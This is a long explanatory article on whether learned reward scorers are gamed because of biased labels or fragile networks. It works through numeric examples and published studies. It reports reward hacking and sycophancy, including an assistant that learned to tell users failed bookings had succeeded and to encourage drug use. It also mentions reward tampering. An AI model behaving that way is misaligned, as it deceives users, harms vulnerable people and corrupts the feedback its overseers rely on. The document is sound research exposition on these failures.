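# Is the gaming of learned reward scorers caused by biased labels or by fragile neural networks?

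## How a learned scorer is trained, optimised and gamed

A learned scorer is a model trained on labels to rate outputs such as summaries, translations, candidate drug molecules or the movements of a robot. The labels are judgements of such outputs and come from people, laboratory measurements or another model. Labels are slow and expensive to obtain, but a scorer can rate a new output almost at once, so developers use the scorer instead and have a second system produce outputs that score as high as possible. This often works up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while the quality of the outputs stalls or falls. Researchers call this gaming, reward hacking or overoptimisation, and they explain it in two main ways. The labels may have rewarded the wrong thing, or the scorer, usually a neural network, may give high scores to outputs that its own labellers would have rejected.

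### Collecting labels and fitting a scorer

The pipeline has three steps: collect labels, fit a scorer to them, and optimise outputs against the scorer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed hired labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. The team gathered 64,832 comparisons, trained a scorer to predict the labellers' choices, and then trained a language model to write summaries that scored well.

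Labels come mostly in two forms. A rating attaches a number to a single output, such as five out of seven for a summary or a measured potency for a molecule. Fitting a scorer to ratings is ordinary regression: the developer adjusts the model's parameters until the average squared difference between score and label is as small as possible. A pairwise comparison records only which of two outputs the labeller preferred. It carries no number, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If S(A) and S(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, then

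P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S(A) − S(B))))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the model with a comparison from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president is, one language model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change. The labeller preferred the Ramaphosa answer. If a scorer gives that answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0, it predicts the labeller's choice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 per cent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the scorer gave to the labeller's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31, but it would have been 1.31 if the labeller had picked Zuma. Over thousands of comparisons, reducing this loss pushes the scores of two answers apart when labellers agree on which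 is better and keeps them close when labellers are split.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

For text, the scorer is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. Developers ordinarily test a scorer by how often it agrees with labellers on outputs outside the training data, and by this measure scorers can do about as well as people. Stiennon and colleagues' larger scorer matched labellers' preferences 66.5 per cent of the time on news articles, which were absent from its training comparisons, while labellers matched each other 66.9 per cent of the time.

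### Optimising outputs against the scorer

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n selection. It samples n outputs from a generator, rates them all with the scorer and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the generator. A larger n yields higher scores and outputs that the generator would seldom have produced in a single attempt.

The standard measure of that drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over outputs from the new process, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the new process than under the old one. It is zero when the two processes are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The usual figure for best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, so a typical selected output is about 370 times likelier than it was before selection. Because the formula is logarithmic, increasing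 n further adds little divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went from 1,000 samples to 60,000, which raised the divergence only from about 6 nats to about 10.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers treat it as exact. They illustrate the gap with a generator that has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long texts the formula is close if n is not too large, because each text is so improbable that n draws hardly ever contain a repeat.

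Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator writes an output, the scorer rates it, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become likelier. Left alone, this can carry the generator a very long way from where it started, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score:

reward = S(x) − β · log(p_new(x) / p_start(x))

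Here p_start(x) and p_new(x) are the probabilities of output x under the starting model and the model in training, and β sets how strongly drift is penalised. With β at 0.1, an output that has become 100 times likelier loses 0.46 points. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the scorer saw in training. How much the penalty protects is less certain. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on quality as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach a comparable result. KL is therefore a fair measure of optimisation pressure (how hard outputs are selected or trained for score) within one method,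 but a poor one for comparing methods.

Chemists often use genetic search instead. The program keeps a pool of candidate molecules, makes altered copies of the best ones, scores the copies, keeps the best and repeats. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (2023) explains that this works because molecules with similar structures usually have similar activities, so it is sensible to search among molecules similar to a good one. Genetic search needs only scores from the scorer, so the scorer need not be a neural network. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, ran genetic search and two other optimisers against random forests, which score a molecule by a vote among many decision trees.

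Where the scorer is a neural network, an optimiser can also pass gradients through it. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest, and the optimiser takes a step that way, again and again:

x_next = x + η · (gradient of S at x)

The number η sets the size of the step. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this gradient method as prevalent for design problems in which nobody can test new candidates during the search. Unlike best-of-n, which can return only something the generator might have produced anyway, plain gradient steps are computed from the scorer's own parameters and can lead to inputs unlike anything in the labelled data.

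### What gaming looks like

Gaming means that optimisation raises the score while true quality stalls or falls. True quality is how good an output is by the standard the scorer was meant to capture. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) use the term in nearly the same way in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, and Skalse and colleagues (2022) give a formal definition for pairs of reward functions.

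A small invented case shows the mechanism, with numbers from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A tenant asks an advice service whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and the service's model has three possible answers. It gives a full, correct answer 49 per cent of the time (true quality 0.9, score 0.62) and a thin but correct one 49 per cent of the time (quality 0.6, score 0.48). In the remaining 2 per cent it gives a warm, confident reply that gets the law wrong (quality 0.4, score 0.64). Best-of-n selection then produces these averages:

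| n | Share of warm, wrong replies | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The score keeps rising as n grows. Quality rises until n = 4, because selection is mostly replacing thin answers with full ones, and then falls well below its starting point as the rare reply appears in more batches. An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of this, because the scorer would correctly rank 92 per cent of pairs of different answers drawn from the unoptimised model.

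Real curves have the same shape. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers against an early version of their scorer, varying the KL penalty, and had labellers compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the scorer predicted, and eventually the scorer's ratings were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

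Gaming leaves the scorer and its inputs intact, unlike tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that computes or delivers its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game program that alters the sensor counting its points. A system might also rewrite the code of its reward function or, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes, influence the feedback used to train that function. Pang and colleagues avoid the phrase "reward hacking" because it often covers both tampering and gaming. Gaming can in principle be solved by improving the reward model, according to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A better scorer does not stop a system from overwriting the score, however, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that tampering calls for designs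 in which the system has no control over its reward signal.

### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Language model developers call learned scorers reward models, chemists call them property predictors, and researchers in translation and summarisation call them learned metrics and use them mainly to compare finished systems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and metrics are the same kind of object, since both take generated content and return a number for its quality, and that two communities study them with little contact. In his analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10 per cent of citations went from one field to the other, though the figure is rough because he identified the fields by keywords in titles and abstracts. He also compared a small translation metric from 2022 with GPT-4o, a much larger general model, on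 a set of difficult translation pairs built to examine reward models. The metric picked the better translation into Chinese 86 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for GPT-4o, but did clearly worse than GPT-4o on translations into English.

Gehrmann still advises against merging the fields. Metrics tend to measure one narrow aspect of quality, whereas a reward model has to cover many tasks and the policies of the company that deploys it. Another reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A metric used as the training target is therefore a poor judge of the system trained on it. But the two are similar enough that an experiment on a translation metric can also be evidence about what causes gaming in reward models, as long as the labels and the optimiser are comparable.

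### Why the cause matters

One remedy, optimising less, can be used without knowing what causes the gaming. In the deposit case, the service would stop at n = 4. But to find that point, it would have to measure true quality as n increased, using the verdicts that the scorer was supposed to replace. It would also give up whatever a better scorer could have gained from further selection.

To improve the scorer, the developer does need to know why it is gamed. If the labels are biased, the developer needs better labelling, with clearer instructions, more expert labellers and closer supervision. Stiennon and colleagues did this after an earlier project had found that its labellers and its researchers meant different things by quality. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement throughout, until labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of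 the time (researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time). The work took thousands of labeller hours. If the network is fragile, the developer should instead spend the money on training, for example on a larger scorer or on examples chosen to expose its errors. The same team found that doubling the scorer's size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons, and doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1, though the deposit case shows that such accuracy may be a poor measure of how easily a scorer is gamed.

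Published papers disagree about whether labels or the model cause reward hacking. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) blames wrong labels in general rather than a consistent bias. It estimates that the share of wrong labels in the public preference datasets it examined ranges from small to nearly half. Kim and colleagues blame the reward model's inaccuracies where it has no training data.

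The deposit table could reflect either biased labels or a fragile network. If the labellers preferred warm replies and the scorer learned that preference accurately, a larger network would learn it even more accurately, and the money spent on it would be wasted. If the labellers would have marked the warm reply down and the scorer got it wrong, a new labelling guide would not fix the scorer's error, and the warm reply would keep its score of 0.64.

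## What the two explanations say and how to divide an error between them

The deposit table sets scores beside true quality, which is enough to show gaming but not to explain it. A widely used formal definition has the same limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take two reward functions and a set of policies, meaning rules for choosing actions or outputs. They call the pair hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

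J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average total rewards under each function. One of their examples is a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the robot earns reward only for the attic. The robot therefore earns 1 point for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms, which are worth 2 points to them.

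Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may randomise freely among its actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. Almost any imperfect scorer is therefore hackable, though they add that this is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. The definition does not depend on why the two functions differ. The robot's reward is hackable whether the owner forgot to mention the other rooms or a scorer trained on the owner's correct ratings failed to learn that those rooms count. Telling these cases apart requires a third quantity, the labellers' own verdict.

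### Fit error and labelling bias

The label target, L(x), is the verdict that the labelling process would give on output x on average, if asked about x many times. With S(x) for the score and T(x) for true quality, the scorer's error splits into two parts:

S(x) − T(x) = [S(x) − L(x)] + [L(x) − T(x)]

The difference S(x) − L(x) is fit error, the gap between the scorer's output and the label target. The difference L(x) − T(x) is labelling bias, a systematic gap between what labellers approve and what is good. The equation holds for any scorer and any labellers because L(x) cancels.

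In the deposit case, the warm, wrong reply has a true quality of 0.40 and a score of 0.64. Suppose the labellers, few of whom know tenancy law, would rate it 0.55 on average. The score's error of 0.24 then consists of 0.15 labelling bias and 0.09 fit error. The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the labellers' average were 0.70, the bias would be 0.30 and the fit error −0.06, so the fit error would offset a little of the bias.

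Gao and colleagues describe the same division in words. They distinguish a mismatch between the reward model and the labels from a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and say that their experiments capture only the first. The subtraction makes sense only if all three quantities share a scale. Scorers trained on pairwise comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, so for them the identity applies to the difference between two outputs, not to a single output.

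Label noise is the random scatter of individual labels around the label target. If five labellers rate the warm reply 0.30, 0.50, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75, their average is 0.55. The spread among the ratings is noise, and the gap from 0.55 down to 0.40 is bias. Collecting more labels of the same kind averages out the noise but does not change the bias. The identity has no separate term for noise because L(x) is already an average, but noise can add to fit error when a scorer has too few labels to recover that average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a fixed model in place of human labellers and found that gaming could appear without any label noise and was more pronounced with 25 per cent random noise.

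The boundary between noise and bias depends on how developers ask for labels and whose opinions they count. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with two types of action. Labellers always recognise type A's value of 1, but they recognise type B's value of 10 only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise judge it to be 0. Ratings would favour B, with an average of 4 against 1, but A would win 60 per cent of pairwise comparisons. The paper also notes that current methods treat disagreement between labellers as noise, so the majority view prevails. If the minority was right, or had different needs, averaging turns a real disagreement into labelling bias.

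Fit error includes the effects of noisy labels and of a model too simple to represent the labellers' standard. It also includes coverage gaps, where a kind of output is too rare in the labelled data for the labels to determine its score, and mistakes learned from spurious correlations, which are features that go with high labels in the data but do not make an output good. Adversarial sensitivity is only the part of fit error in which small or meaningless changes to an input, found by search, move the score a lot. If a stray bracket lifts the warm reply from 0.55 to 0.64 and no labeller would care about the bracket, the scorer is adversarially sensitive. If the scorer adds 0.09 to every long reply because the long replies in its training data happened to be good, it has learned a simple wrong rule that a random forest could also have learned. Both are fit errors, but "fragile network" describes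 the bracket case much better than the length rule.

### Three routes to gaming

Pang and colleagues sort gaming into three types by how an undesirable pattern earns a high reward, and they reproduce each type in small experiments. The types do not exactly match the two terms of the identity, because one type includes cases of both.

| Route | Example | Term in the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic misannotation | Labellers judging negotiation carelessly mark all long paragraphs as effective | Labelling bias |
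| Naturally occurring spurious correlation, from the choice of outputs | Every labelled translation containing "united nations" happens to be good | Fit error |
| Naturally occurring spurious correlation, from the choice of labellers | The chosen labellers rate some language varieties higher, whatever the quality | Labelling bias |
| Covariate shift | A negotiating agent drifts into incomprehensible sentences, which the labelled data does not cover | Fit error, through a coverage gap |

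They describe misannotation as noise in the labels, but careless approval of every long paragraph is bias in the sense used here, since a hundred more labels from the same people would repeat it. They group the "united nations" and language-variety cases because in both the scorer learns a pattern that has nothing to do with quality. But labellers would reject gibberish with "united nations" in the middle, so adding such examples to the training data would correct the scorer, whereas labellers who favour one variety of a language would favour it again in new labels.

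### The two arguments and their predictions

The argument that blames the labels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Labellers systematically approve some outputs that are not good.
2. The scorer learns what they approve, including these mistakes.
3. The generator can produce outputs that win approval without being good.
4. Optimisation therefore makes such outputs more common, and the labellers' approval rises with the score while true quality stalls or falls.

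*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* supports the first premise by arguing that reward models learn human approval rather than human benefit. This argument does not depend on any fault in the network.

The argument that blames the network starts from the gaps between labels:

1. Labels cover a tiny share of possible outputs, and many different scorers fit them equally well.
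2. The scorer that training happens to produce rates some outputs far above what the labellers would give them.
3. An optimiser that looks for high scores finds these outputs.
4. The score therefore rises while the labellers' approval, and true quality with it, stalls or falls.

The same work holds that reward models can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data, and that even unlimited data can sometimes be fitted in several ways. The third premise is the most open to challenge, because an overrated output does no harm if the optimiser never reaches it. Best-of-n can select only from what the generator writes, so a scorer that gives absurd scores to random strings of characters may still be safe to use with it.

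Errors also differ in how much they matter once the optimiser reaches them. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward hacking can follow when a bad output scores higher than the truly best one. The warm reply narrowly meets this condition, scoring 0.64 against 0.62 for the full answer. A bad output with a middling score can also do damage by holding up training near it, even though it never scores highest.

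The arguments make opposite predictions about what would happen in four tests:

| Test | If biased labels are the cause | If the network is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Show the gamed outputs to the labellers | They approve | They reject |
| Rate the gamed outputs with a control scorer, trained on the same labels but not used in the optimisation | It gives high scores too | It often gives lower scores |
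| Optimise against a scorer that fits the labels perfectly | Gaming continues | Gaming stops |
| Train the scorer on perfect labels | Gaming stops | Gaming continues |

Showing outputs to labellers is the most direct of these tests, but it works only if the labelling process stays the same. Lawyers given an afternoon would reject the warm reply under either explanation, because their verdict is close to T and not to L. The original labellers would have to judge it, with the same instructions and in the same few minutes. But their approval alone cannot show that anything has gone wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that developers usually evaluate reward models with human approval, the same signal they trained on, so failures in training and evaluation are correlated. Establishing that gaming has occurred therefore requires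 measuring true quality by other means.

A control scorer inherits any bias in the labels it shares with the original scorer, so a low rating from it counts against the label explanation. A high rating is weaker evidence for that explanation, because two networks can make the same error where the labels leave a gap, especially if they began as the same language model. Both would then give a high rating to an output that every labeller would reject.

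### What it means for one of them to be the cause

To call fit error a cause of gaming is to claim that gaming would have stopped without it, with the generator, the optimiser and the optimisation pressure unchanged. The test is to replace S with L, so that the optimiser receives the labellers' average verdict on every output it tries. The matching test for labelling bias replaces L with T and leaves the fit error in place, which turns the score into T + (S − L). Making both replacements leaves only T, which nobody can game. Together the two tests allow four results:

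| | Gaming stops with a perfect fit | Gaming continues with a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Gaming stops with correct labels** | Both causes are needed | Only labelling bias is enough by itself |
| **Gaming continues with correct labels** | Only fit error is enough by itself | Either cause is enough by itself |

The deposit case shows how easily both can be needed. Suppose the labellers would give the full answer 0.75 on average, wary of its length and its legal terms, and the other two answers 0.55:

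| Answer | True quality, T | Label target, L | Score, S | Score with correct labels, T + (S − L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Thin but correct | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Warm but wrong | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The warm reply ranks first only under the actual score. The full answer would beat it by 0.20 with a perfect fit and by 0.28 with correct labels, so either repair would end the gaming. Labelling bias makes up 0.15 of the warm reply's error of 0.24, but the larger part of an error is not always enough by itself to cause gaming. The developer here should make whichever repair is cheaper.

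When either cause is enough by itself to produce the gaming, fixing only one changes little. A developer who rewrote the labelling guide and saw the gaming continue might wrongly decide that the labels had been fine. Sometimes the scores rule out that each cause is enough by itself. The full answer's true score is 0.50 higher than the warm reply's, so each cause would have to shift the gap by more than 0.50 to put the warm reply ahead. Together they would give the warm reply a lead of more than 0.50, but its actual lead is 0.02.

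Gaming can arise even when neither step reverses a preference. Skalse and colleagues point out that unhackability is not transitive. One function may be unhackable with respect to a second, and the second with respect to a third, while the first is hackable with respect to the third. Suppose labellers cannot tell two answers apart, although one is better, and the scorer scores the worse one slightly higher. The scorer still ranks the two answers in the wrong order, even though it contradicts none of the labellers' preferences and those preferences don't contradict the true ranking.

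Both replacements are hard to make in practice. Supplying L for every output would take an enormous number of labels, and retraining a scorer on corrected labels may change its fit errors as well as remove the bias. Researchers come closest by using a gold scorer, which is a fixed model or rule that supplies the labels. Its scores also count as true quality, so L equals T from the start.

### How selection divides the blame

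Most optimisers choose among thousands of outputs, each with its own labelling bias and fit error. A simple statistical model can be used to estimate how much of each ends up in the winner. In this model, a candidate's score is the sum of its true quality, labelling bias and fit error. These vary independently across candidates and are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1, 0.3 and 0.6. The score therefore has a variance of 1 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 1.45 and a standard deviation of about 1.204. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.204 = 3.90 on average.

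Gao and colleagues prove a formula for what lies behind such a score. When quality and error are independent and normal with mean zero, the expected quality of an output with score s is

s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

The same rule divides the winner's score among quality, fit error and labelling bias in proportion to their variances. Quality accounts for 1/1.45 of the score, or 2.69 points, fit error for 0.36/1.45, or 0.97 points, and labelling bias for 0.09/1.45, or 0.24 points. Fit error has twice the standard deviation of labelling bias, so its variance, and therefore its share, is four times as large.

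The two replacements can be tried on this model as well:

| What the optimiser selects on | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score, S | 3.90 | 2.69 |
| The label target, L (perfect fit) | 3.38 | 3.10 |
| T + (S − L) (correct labels) | 3.78 | 2.78 |
| True quality, T | 3.24 | 3.24 |

A perfect fit alone adds 0.41 to the winner's quality, and correct labels alone add only 0.09. But correct labels add 0.14 if the fit is already perfect. Since the value of one repair depends on whether the developer has made the other, there is no unique way to divide the lost quality between the labels and the fit.

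Only the variances among the candidates matter. If labellers overrated every answer by two points, the bias would be huge but would not affect which answer won. A different generator can also change which source of error is larger for the same scorer. If its answers differed greatly in warmth, which the labellers overvalue, and little in the features that the network misjudges, the standard deviations might be 0.6 for bias and 0.3 for fit error, and the two shares would swap. A finding that fit error dominates for one generator and one optimiser may therefore not hold for another pair.

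### When quality falls

In the normal model, expected quality is 69 per cent of the score at every score, so a higher-scoring winner is always better on average. Gao and colleagues call the gap between score and quality regressional Goodhart. Since quality did fall in their experiments, they conclude that the fall had another cause, which they expect to be mainly the reward model's failures on outputs unlike its training data. Some definitions of overoptimisation require a fall in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, describes it as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly means less true reward.

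Other distributions share this property with the normal. Efron proved in 1965 that when independent quantities have log-concave distributions, the expected value of each never decreases as their sum increases. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards, as with the normal, uniform and exponential distributions. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) notes that with two quantities, only one needs to be log-concave. So if the error is log-concave and independent of quality, expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality.

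A temporary fall in average quality as the score rises requires only that the error be concentrated in a few outputs. Suppose that quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and that 2 per cent of outputs, regardless of quality, contain a phrase that adds 3 points to the score. Outputs that score 2.2 have an average quality of about 1.8, because most of them lack the phrase. At a score of 3.4 the average is only about 0.8, because most outputs there contain it. The average then rises again, to 2.0 at a score of 5, because nearly every output there has the phrase and only higher quality can raise the score further.

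A lasting fall in quality requires an error that has heavy tails or depends on quality. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average returns to that of the unselected outputs, because a very high score then almost always comes from one extreme error, which carries no information about quality. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without bound. A KL penalty does not remove the danger from heavy tails. The paper proves that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high score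 with almost no KL divergence from the starting model while being no better than it, because extreme outputs are common enough that making them slightly likelier adds little divergence.

If the error is independent of quality, the selected outputs cannot be worse on average than the unselected ones, even when the error is heavy-tailed, because a better output is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends their analysis to errors that depend on the goal, and finds that even light-tailed errors can then produce the strong form.

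Dependence between error and quality explains the deposit case, where heavy selection lowered average quality from 0.74 to 0.47. The scorer underrated the full answer by 0.28 and the thin one by 0.12 but overrated the warm one by 0.24, so the worse the answer, the more favourable the error. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence also explains the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Dependence can come from the labels or from the fit. Labellers who prefer reassurance to accuracy create it, and so does a network that overrates unfamiliar outputs, if those outputs also tend to be bad. We can therefore learn something about the shape of the total error from a curve of falling quality, but not whether the error came from the labels or from the fit.

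## Gaming that biased labels can produce without any fault in the network

If biased labels alone can cause gaming, it should appear even when the network learns its labels accurately. Pang and colleagues tested this with Sudoku, where a program can check whether any answer is right.

### Sudoku grids that end in 7

A valid Sudoku grid has 81 cells and repeats no digit within a row, a column or a 3×3 box. The generator received the first 36 to 80 cells and had to fill in the rest. The scorer, a very small neural network, estimated the probability that the completed grid was valid. It learned from one million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were invalid, and all 500 ended in 7.

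These errors made up 0.05 per cent of the data, and the scorer still classified 99.3 per cent of held-out grids correctly. But when Pang and colleagues gave it 1,000 complete, invalid grids ending in 7, it classified all of them as valid. When they trained the generator by reinforcement learning, the average score rose above 0.8 and about 85 per cent of its grids ended in 7. The share of valid grids stayed below 15 per cent throughout training. Another generator, trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7 per cent of the time. The wrong labels did serious damage only when a generator was optimised for the score learned from them.

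The scorer rejected all 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7 but had too few cells, probably because its training data included 100,000 incomplete grids labelled invalid. It had learned that complete grids ending in 7 are valid, and no label in its training data contradicted this.

The experiment's main weakness is that no correctly labelled grid ended in 7, although about one valid grid in nine normally would. Pang and colleagues therefore made two changes at once, adding wrong labels and removing the correct ones that would have contradicted them. The training data contained 400,000 complete, invalid grids with correct labels. If one in nine of those had ended in 7, there would have been about 44,000 counterexamples, and only about one in 90 labels on invalid grids ending in 7 would have been wrong. A scorer trained on that data would probably have rejected such grids.

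Whether the scorer made a fit error depends on what the 500 labels represent. If they represent labellers who approve every complete grid ending in 7, the scorer correctly learned what those labellers approve, and the whole error is labelling bias. Pang and colleagues' aim supports this reading, since they wanted to simulate systematic mistakes, such as labellers misjudging a rare topic. If the labels instead represent 500 slips by people who would normally spot an invalid grid, the scorer filled a coverage gap wrongly. Random slips would not all have involved grids ending in the same digit, but the experiment had no labellers who could settle the question. Correcting the 500 labels would almost certainly have removed the reward for ending in 7, so the wrong labels were necessary for this gaming. The experiment does not show that they would have been enough to cause it with ordinary coverage.

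### Labellers who reward agreement

People may also prefer answers that agree with them, even when those answers are wrong. An assistant's tendency to seek approval in this way is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in a public set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the labellers' choices from these features. This model predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter scorer trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an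 answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

A small preference among labellers can dominate the output of an optimised generator. Suppose labellers choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a scorer that fits them perfectly scores the agreeable answer log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points, higher, and best-of-n selection then picks it over the other every time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, run to its optimum, multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(S/β), where S is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.24 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer over the other by 11. If the two started out equally likely, the agreeable one now appears 92 per cent of the time, even though the scorer matches the labellers' preferences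 exactly. When the user is mistaken, the labellers' preference for truth favours the other answer, and the result depends on which preference is stronger.

Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd-workers without internet access chose between an answer that persuasively endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The scorer that Anthropic had used to train its Claude 2 assistant behaved similarly, and on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the endorsement 45 per cent of the time. The label explanation predicts this resemblance. But some of the scorer's labels came from an AI system, and the scorer and the workers may have erred on different misconceptions even though their overall rates were similar.

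For each misconception, the team then sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the one that the scorer rated highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent when an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth chose the answers. This compares the score with true quality, but not with what the human labellers would prefer. Having crowd-workers choose among the same answers would have shown how much of the 50-point difference came from human preferences.

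A scorer that sometimes rewards sycophancy doesn't always make a generator more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 scorer to choose among up to 32 answers from a model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. However, some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

### Training on approval without a fitted scorer

Fit error is impossible if the optimiser receives the labellers' verdicts directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations, with fresh conversations each round. They used no separate scorer, so the score and the label target were the same.

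In one set of conversations, users asked for help with bookings, such as flights, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should travel, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another set, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and the assistant learned to provide it. The assistant began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had almost always behaved safely. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users were easily swayed, the assistant learned to recognise them and gave the others appropriate advice.

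Gaming therefore continued even with a perfect fit, so this demonstration is clearer than the Sudoku experiment. Williams and colleagues argue that the cause is imperfect feedback, not their training method, and a different method gave similar results in preliminary tests. However, language models played the users, and real people might not share their bias. The team thinks at least some minorities of users could plausibly give such feedback, and cites separate evidence that trained models can mislead paid human evaluators. The team calls another of its scenarios unrealistic. In that scenario, the assistant persuades a user to try something harmful, the simulation makes the experience pleasant, and the user's later ratings rise. Changing the user's experience to get better ratings is also closer to tampering than to gaming.

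### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

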